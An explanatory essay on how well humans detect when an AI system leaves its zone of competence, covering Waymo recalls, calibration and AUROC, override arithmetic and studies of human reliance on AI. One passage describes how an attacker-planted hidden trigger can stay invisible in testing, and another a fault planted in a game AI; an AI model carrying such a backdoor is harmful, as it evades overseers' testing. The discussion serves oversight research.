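# Can humans tell when an AI system has left its zone of competence?

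## What a zone of competence is, and what it takes to notice its edge

AI systems read medical scans, drive taxis and write software. The good ones are right most of the time, but their mistakes are usually concentrated in certain situations. A system that reads scans may do well on one hospital's images and badly on another's, and a driving system may handle rain but fail at roadworks. The output often looks much the same in both cases. The overseer, who has to decide whether to accept, check or override that output, therefore needs some idea of where the system stops being reliable.

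A system's zone of competence is the set of inputs on which its error rate stays below a stated tolerance. An input is whatever the system receives for one decision, such as a scan, a question or a stretch of road. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that the main danger is silent failure, in which a system outside the conditions it can handle keeps giving confident answers.

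### A tolerance and a grouping

The edge of an AI's zone of competence depends on the error rate people choose to tolerate, so it can move even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. If we tolerate an error rate of up to 10%, only the ordinary cases are inside the zone. If we tolerate only 2%, neither kind is inside, and if we tolerate 50%, both are.

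Grouping matters just as much, because an error rate is measured over a set of inputs. The AI's error rate across both kinds of case is 8.5%, which is under 10%. If nobody separates the two kinds, all of its work therefore counts as inside the zone, including the tenth on which it fails 40% of the time. If every input is its own group, the zone is just the list of inputs that the AI happens to get right, and nobody can draw up that list without already having the answers. A useful grouping relies on features that an overseer can see beforehand.

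Both effects show up in measurements of real systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task can be (in the time a human expert would need) before an agent's predicted success rate drops to a given level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent one such "time horizon" for 50% success and a shorter one for 80%. It gives none for 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Strict tolerances are hard to verify in general. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and must run a new set of trials for every group.

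GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Judged by task length alone, the agent looks about 50% reliable on all of these tasks, but someone who knew what separates the thirds could place some of them in a much safer group. How much safer is hard to say, because METR normally makes six runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% succeeds on all six about a quarter of the time. When it revised its set of tasks, METR (2026) stressed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks being measured.

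### Unfamiliar, wrong and error-prone

An unfamiliar input, a wrong answer and a region where wrong answers are common can each occur without the other two, though people often confuse them.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in a system's training or testing, but the system may still handle it well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) that its technology transfers readily to new environments. If that is right, a street in a city where its cars have never driven is unfamiliar but not especially risky.

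An AI can also give a wrong answer to a routine input well inside its zone. In every 100 cases, the invented AI makes 4.5 errors inside the zone and 4 outside it. It errs on only 5% of ordinary cases, but these are so common that they account for more than half of its errors.

An AI's error-prone region can consist of familiar situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in an AI that fought battles in a strategy game. One fault made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Neither condition is unusual, so a detector of strange inputs would have little to catch. This fault occurs every time both conditions hold, but in other error-prone regions an AI can sometimes be right, as GPT-5 was each time it completed one of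 the tasks on which it was inconsistent.

Shakhovska and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare safeguards. A method that flags anomalous inputs shows that one input is unusual, but not how reliable the prediction is or how widespread the problem is.

### A zone written down in advance

Makers of self-driving cars have to write down something like a zone of competence, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The version Waymo gave California in August 2026 covers all road types, including freeways, at all speed limits and times of day, and in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. It doesn't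 mention floodwater or roadworks, though Waymo reserves the option to restrict its cars around certain road features or in certain weather.

Such a document groups inputs and states the design intent for them, but it contains no error rate. *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, also asks a maker to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

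A system can detect a hazard and still fail to stop for it, as happened with a Waymo car on April 20, 2026. The empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo then narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of such floods.

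Waymo's cars failed at roadworks at least partly because they didn't recognize them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume in late June. Then three more cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways, as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways* (2026) reported. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions.

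The written zone was therefore wider than the one the regulator would accept. Whether freeways were outside the cars' competence depends partly on how much failure is tolerable. Seven cars is a small number compared with the 3,871 in the recall, but there is good reason to set the tolerance very low when people are working on foot beside fast traffic.

More testing would not necessarily have found the edge. Shakhovska and colleagues prove a theorem that shows why, using two models that are identical except that the second gives weight to one extra feature, which is zero in every test case. The two models therefore produce the same outputs throughout the test, and their accuracy, calibration and confidence match exactly. In use, the feature is nonzero for some inputs, and the second model gets those wrong. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker works this way, and so does a sensor channel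 that carries no signal until conditions are bad. The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist, but not that deployed systems usually have such a feature. It also doesn't rule out detecting the feature by examining a model's internal workings or by monitoring inputs after deployment.

### Three occasions for noticing

An overseer can notice trouble from the task itself, before the AI attempts it. On November 23, 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Noticing trouble this early depends on the overseer's mental model of what the system can do. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) formalizes this model as a function that assigns each input "true" or "false" according to whether the person trusts the AI to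 get it right. People develop the model through experience with the system, so an update can make it outdated. The model can also be as simple as a rule. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) cites earlier research that described an AI's error boundary with conditions such as the patient being old and having high blood pressure.

People get a second chance to notice the edge when they can inspect the answer. Less than a week before the forecast-based pause, Waymo had stopped service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A stationary taxi is an easy error to spot, but errors in other outputs are harder to find. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on university mathematics, explains this difference by distinguishing bounded checks from unbounded ones.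 Substituting a solution back into its equation is a bounded check and takes little effort. Deciding whether a growth process calls for an exponential or a logistic model is an unbounded check, which takes about as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because the error may look plausible.

The remaining chance to notice the edge comes when the system itself signals it, through a warning, a low confidence score or an abstention (a refusal to answer). The flooded car in April produced a similar signal internally, but it was not enough to make the car stop. A signal has to reach a person or mechanism that will act on it.

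### Relying too much and too little

Psychologists and engineers studied these failures long before current AI. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided poor use of automation into misuse, meaning over-reliance, and disuse, meaning neglect or under-use. In the narrower sense that suits single decisions, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting a correct one.

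Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of their benefit. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, warn surgeons against two kinds of over-reliance, following a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the system stayed silent. The tendency behind both is usually called automation bias.

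False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the hazard was. Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of cases, and an alarm catches 90% of hazards but also goes off in 5% of safe cases. In 1,000 cases, the alarm will go off correctly 9 times and falsely about 50 times, so an operator who starts to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience.

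Whether overseers' trust rises and falls with the system's competence matters more than how much they trust it overall. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and the two can diverge, for instance when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to engage it. They also describe an experiment in which people with a high general readiness to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with a low readiness caught 18.7%. This is one condition of one study, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it suggests that a trusting disposition is not the same as over-reliance.

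### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

The same two questions, about the level of trust and its placement, apply to any confidence signal. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a signal is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. The table shows three invented signals for the same five answers.

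| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | wrong | 60% | 92% | 70% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 91% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 60% right | 60% | 95.4% | 60% |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. Signal C gives the right answer the higher score in every pair except one, where answer 3 is right at 50% and answer 4 is wrong at 70%, so its AUROC is 5/6. Signal A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

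Signal A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Signal B is overconfident by 35 points, yet an overseer who checked every answer below 95% would catch both errors without any unnecessary checks. Because B's numbers are miscalibrated, someone would first have to find that threshold. With enough past cases, they could do so and relabel B's scale to correct the overconfidence. Relabelling can't make A useful for choosing what to check, because A contains no information that distinguishes the answers.

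Lee and See apply similar ideas to people's trust in automation. They define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability, and resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is close to discrimination but not identical to it. They also define specificity, the extent to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An overseer who gives an AI the same 60% trust on every case is behaving like signal A.

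### When overriding pays

The AI described earlier is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases outside its zone, which make up 10% of the total. Suppose it is paired with a person who is right on 80% of both kinds. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%, while the person alone gets 80%. Even perfect switching, with the person taking every outside case and no others, gives 93.5%, two percentage points more than always following the AI.

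Real overseers miss some outside cases and override some ordinary ones. Let *h* be the share of outside cases that the person overrides and *f* the share of ordinary ones. Each outside case overridden gains 20 points of accuracy on average (80% in place of 60%), and outside cases are a tenth of the total, so the gain is 0.02*h*. Each ordinary case overridden loses 15 points, and ordinary cases are nine-tenths of the total, so the loss is 0.135*f*. Hence:

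accuracy = 0.915 + 0.02*h* − 0.135*f*

Overriding raises accuracy only if *h* is more than 6.75 times *f*. If a person catches half of the outside cases (*h* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one ordinary case in ten (*f* = 0.1), accuracy is 0.915 + 0.01 − 0.0135, or 91.15%, which is lower than the 91.5% they would get by never overriding. Even someone who caught every outside case would have to leave at least 85% of the ordinary ones alone. A person who overrides at random has *h* equal to *f*, and so lowers accuracy no matter how often they override.

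For the general condition, let *q* be the share of cases outside the zone. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the AI's accuracy on ordinary and outside cases, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the person's. Overriding adds *q*(*p*₂ − *a*₂)*h* and subtracts (1 − *q*)(*a*₁ − *p*₁)*f*. When the AI is better on ordinary cases and the person better outside, it therefore pays if

*h* / *f* > [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × [(*a*₁ − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *a*₂)]

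The second bracket depends on the person as well as the AI. If the person is no better than the AI outside the zone, *p*₂ − *a*₂ is zero or negative, and there is no gain from spotting those cases, even if the person spots every one. This is why *Who Should I Trust* estimates the person's chance of being right on each case as well as the AI's.

The first bracket grows quickly as outside cases become rare. If they make up 1% of the total and nothing else changes, *h* must be more than 74 times *f*. So a person can seldom improve on an AI that seldom leaves its zone by stepping in. Research on alarms points the same way, although its baseline is a person working alone. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a finding that a person with an alarm outperforms that baseline only when false alarms are fairly few.

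This arithmetic counts all errors equally. If errors outside the zone are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, the threshold falls from 6.75 to 0.675, and even indiscriminate overriding does more good than harm. A regulator may well weigh errors this way for cars driving among construction workers.

The example also assumes that the person recognises the kind of case but cannot tell whether the particular answer is wrong. If the person could instead pick out exactly the AI's wrong answers, inside or outside the zone, and got 80% of those cases right, accuracy would rise to 98.3%. That is well above the 93.5% from perfect knowledge of the zone, because most of the AI's errors lie inside the zone and most of its answers outside the zone are correct. But the person would have to be able to tell that an answer is wrong before knowing the right one.

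## Predicting from the task where an AI will fail

The first chance to avoid an AI's mistake is when someone decides whether to give it the task. Managers make similar decisions about employees on fairly little evidence. If a person wrote a good report on one market, they can probably write a good one on the next. People seem to reason about AI in much the same way, which misleads them when an AI does one task well but fails at another that a person with the same skill could do.

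### Inferring one ability from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge from a model's answer to one question whether it will get another right. After seeing model *f* answer question *x*′, a person assigns a probability *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) to the model getting another question *x* right. The difference between this and *b*(*x* | *f*), the probability they assigned before seeing the answer, is how much the answer changed their belief.

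These beliefs matter because they decide what people use the model for. On an ordinary benchmark, a model's score is

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the weight of question *x* in the test, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When people choose the questions, the score becomes

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the weight of *x* among the questions people give to that particular model. A better model gets more questions right, which raises *t*. But people who see its successes may start asking it things it can't do, which changes *h*.

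Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who has noticed the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only right answers. The same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

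With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers, and the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. Switching to the second model therefore leaves the user worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one gets right everything the other does, provided neither is always right or always wrong. It happens if a user gives the stronger model questions it fails and the weaker one questions it can answer. Few people would be that unlucky, so the practical question is how people actually generalize.

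The researchers ran an online survey in which participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The 18,972 responses cover 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and collected more of those.

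BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting which of 492 new pairs changed people's beliefs. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right achieved 0.60. People therefore generalize in fairly regular ways. They also react more to failure than to success. BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual results of eight models. A belief *b* scores *b* if the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, and they rescale the average score to lie between 0 and 1. The weight *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when its chance of success is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. Three of the eight models scored as follows.

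| Model | 50% bar | 90% bar | 95% bar | 99% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, did the opposite. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

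The ranking at 99% deserves little weight, because only 0.013 separates first from last and the estimates come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores themselves are more informative, because with *α* at 99 they are close to the average doubt people felt about questions the model got wrong. By this estimate, people who had seen one answer were roughly 60% confident that the model would correctly answer questions it then failed, for GPT-4 and Alpaca alike.

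Some of these mistaken predictions are understandable. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, yet Llama-2 (70B) worked out the quantity correctly but got the sum wrong. It also tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle.

### What people find hard

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, whereas a language model's errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics. Their argument is a reason to doubt the natural rule of trusting an AI with whatever people find easy and checking whatever they find hard. If it were strictly true, people couldn't predict from a task whether a model was likely to fail at it.

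The measurements don't support so strong a claim, even for older models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They rated the difficulty of each question from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of the percentage of people who would fail it. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for one family of models on addition.

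So human difficulty did predict errors, but the models were generally unreliable even on easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of even the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. An overseer who could accept very few errors and sorted questions by how hard they looked would have found almost no group where the models were accurate enough.

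The wording of a prompt also affected whether a model succeeded. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the same sum ends in an equals sign. A person judging the difficulty of the sum would have no reason to treat the two differently. These models are now outdated, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

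A test on Dutch word puzzles suggests that AI models still tend to do worse on problems that people find harder, but that this is less useful for predicting where a strong model will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles where all three were correct and 17.8% of those where all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. The researchers examined those puzzles by hand and couldn't find a single cause. An overseer who took over whatever looked hard from such a model would mostly take over puzzles that the model solves better than they do.

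Two tasks can also look equally hard but differ in whether an AI helps. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, named this unevenness the "jagged technological frontier". Their experiment, first released as a working paper in 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster on average, and produced better work than those without it.

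Another task outside the frontier was a business case in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Those without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% for the two groups with GPT-4, according to a summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Anyone who had foreseen the failure could have worked without GPT-4, so many of these highly selected professionals evidently didn't foresee it, even though they were doing a familiar kind of work.

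According to an MIT Sloan article on the study, the researchers designed that case so that GPT-4 would make an error, so it doesn't show how often consultants would encounter such a task in an ordinary week. The lower accuracy also combines two lapses, failing to predict the error from the task and failing to catch it in GPT-4's answer.

### Simple questions in 2026

The best models now make far fewer errors on easy tasks, but they still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built a test for these errors. They started with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the narrow ability involved, such as counting objects or obeying a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each ability. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to judge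 it simple to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to fail.

The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One published question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

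On a single attempt, the top five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, which credits a model for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Some drop was inevitable, because a model has 16 chances to fail in each family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get through a family without an error only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 92.4% of families perfectly. With its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%, random errors would have given about 70%.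 Errors concentrated in this way should be easier to predict than errors scattered evenly across tasks.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include images. Even so, a question with an image produced roughly twice as many errors or more as one without. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text. An overseer in late 2026 could reasonably check any answer that depends on counting things in a picture or tracing a route through it.

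The error rates can't be taken as typical of simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some model had already got wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, which is below the leading models' score. These averages don't show whether people and models miss the same questions.

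### Distorted images and unfamiliar cases

For images, there is a direct comparison. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used an existing set of results from people and models that had to name objects in distorted images. Some images were blurred and others had lost contrast. It is hard to say how much blur is equivalent to how much lost contrast, so the researchers measured every distortion by its effect on people:

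Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted images − mean accuracy on clean images) / spread of accuracy on clean images

They first converted accuracies to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A distortion that barely affects people's accuracy has a Δ near zero, and a severe one has a large negative Δ. The scores fell into four groups, from distortions that left performance roughly normal to ones so extreme that people could only guess.

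Models were usually more accurate than people on clean images, and their accuracy fell roughly as people's did when the distortions got worse. Xu and colleagues then compared which images each got wrong. Two people tended to miss the same images far more than a person and any of the models did. So someone looking at a badly blurred picture has good reason to expect more errors from a model, but much less basis for guessing which blurred pictures it will miss, because the pictures they find hard are a better guide to other people's errors than to a model's.

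Recognising that a case is unfamiliar is also different from relying less on the AI. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports randomized experiments on three tasks, including guessing people's professions from short biographies. Some cases resembled the AI's training data and others didn't. The AI outperformed people who had its help, but by less on the unfamiliar cases. The gap may have narrowed because people judged those cases better, or only because the AI did worse on them, so disagreeing with it did less harm. The experiments also tested interactive explanations, which let people explore the AI's predictions. Participants found the AI more useful with these explanations, but their decisions improved little.

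### Learning where the boundary is

Someone who uses the same AI every day can learn from its mistakes instead of relying on first impressions. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a short version of this process with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. All participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

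The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what they thought a chance to use the tool was worth. Each task had a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid that price, rather than their bid, and used the tool. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

People clearly noticed the errors but lowered their bids only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. They were furthest below the calculated bids for the most reliable tool, which looks like under-reliance. Caution about losing money and doubts about their own ability to write a good prompt could each explain part of this.

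Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, because earlier studies had found that easy errors lower people's estimates of a system's accuracy. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could have missed a real effect of one or two cents. Easy errors did detectably affect how useful participants expected AI to be in general.

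To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues propose separating a boundary's alignment, or how well it matches what the user expected, from its clarity, or how sure the user is of where it lies. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, but people know what it can do. In the experiment, "fails on small diagrams" may have been odder than "fails on large diagrams", but it was about as easy to spot. That would explain why the bids were similar, though the experiment didn't vary clarity and so can't confirm it.

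Average bids also measure only how much people used the tool overall, while knowing a boundary helps only if people rely on the tool less where it fails. A participant who had learned that it failed on small diagrams should have bid little on those and a lot on large ones, which could leave their average unchanged.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues examined what helps people predict where an AI will fail in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Participants judged whether products were defective, with advice from an AI whose errors followed a rule the researchers had set. People worked better with the AI when the rule involved few features, and when the AI failed consistently under the rule's conditions instead of only some of the time.

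A boundary can meet the second condition and still be nearly impossible to learn if it depends on features that people wouldn't otherwise look at. The strategy-game AI described earlier always stopped attacking when an enemy stood in one corner of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Many players might notice the corner, but hardly any would think to check whether the number of Marines was odd.

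The failures also have to be common enough to stand out from ordinary errors. If a tenth of cases are unusual, the invented AI from the previous section makes nearly as many errors on those as on all the ordinary ones. An attentive user might well see the pattern within a few hundred cases if they find out about every error, which many users don't. If only 1% of cases are unusual, the AI makes four errors on unusual cases and about 50 on ordinary ones in 1,000 cases, and the pattern would be easy to miss.

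One remedy is to choose the examples from which people learn when to rely on the AI. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, model a learner as someone who remembers a set of examples and applies the lesson of each to similar cases. Their method selects the examples that would best teach such a learner when to rely on the AI. They tested it with crowd workers on questions that required combining several pieces of text. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples later performed better, but they may have been more capable to begin with, so it isn't clear how much the teaching helped.

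### When the model changes

Whatever users learn is about a particular version of an AI, and versions change quickly. Kelly and colleagues used models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose their questions in May and June 2026. By the time they published in November, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models led the test.

An update can make a user and an AI perform worse together even if it makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* measures an update's compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose a job involves 100 equally common kinds of case, and the old version handles 80 correctly. A user has learned exactly which 80 these are, does the other 20 without the AI, and gets 16 of them right, so together they get 96 out of 100.

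The new version handles 85 kinds correctly, but these include only 72 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 90%. A user who keeps the old habits now gets 72 right answers from the AI and the same 16 from their own work. The total is 88, eight points lower than before the update, even though the AI alone improved by five. If the user learns the new boundary perfectly and is as accurate as before on the remaining 15 kinds, the total rises to 97, one point higher than before the update.

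Developers can reduce this harm by penalising new errors during training, as the paper proposes. But even an update with no new errors is safe only for users who keep using the AI as before. Its new successes may lead others to trust it with tasks it can't do, like the user who saw a model solve multivariable calculus and then relied on it for all of mathematics.

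## Recognising a wrong answer once it has been given

The consultants who used GPT-4 on a task outside its abilities had another chance to avoid the mistake, because they could read its answer before handing in their own. How much this helps depends on how people judge an answer. They can compare it with something they know or can look up, check whether its parts agree with each other, or go by surface features such as fluency, length and tone.

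### What each kind of check can catch

People can check whether an AI response is consistent without outside knowledge. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and showed some of them an AI response of "yes". The explanation below it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. That is just under half, so anyone who does the division can see that the explanation contradicts the answer.

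People can also compare one answer with another. A participant in a smaller study by the same researchers wanted to know whether Tesla's first car debuted before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates lead to opposite answers. The participant noticed the discrepancy, asked three more rounds of questions and got the right answer.

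But an answer can be consistent and still wrong. Another question in that study involved putting one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. The last square of a board with *n* squares holds 2^(*n* − 1) grains. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size of board. An answer that assumed 64 squares, as on a chessboard, would give 2^63, and every step after the assumption would be correct. Rereading the working or redoing the sum would not reveal the error. The participant given this question initially judged ChatGPT's answer correct, and discovered the error only by checking sources.

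Surface cues would not have helped with the Go board either. They can expose an error only if wrong answers tend to look different from right ones, and language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which coherent wording and a confident tone led people to overestimate how reliable an answer was.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested which kinds of error different checks expose in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). They rewrote the explanations that three small language models gave for their answers, then had other AI models judge whether each answer was right. One method compared an explanation with alternative answers to the same question and marked where they disagreed. This improved the judgments for all three models on two sets of maths problems, but had mixed effects on factual questions.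 Judgments on factual questions improved consistently only when a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones. So mistakes in reasoning often show up as disagreements between answers, but detecting mistakes of fact usually requires information from outside the answer.

### What models know and what people think they know

A model often has some internal indication that an answer is doubtful, even when the answer's wording gives no hint. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took a model's confidence to be the probability it gave its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

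The 301 participants never saw these numbers. Each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

To measure miscalibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's score on this measure and the model's. The discrimination gap is the same comparison using AUROC.

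The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' confidence scored about 0.75 for multiple choice and 0.78 for trivia, while people scored only 0.59 to 0.60. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

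People's miscalibration on multiple-choice questions was mainly overconfidence in the models' answers. Some of this comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overrated them. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

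A further experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

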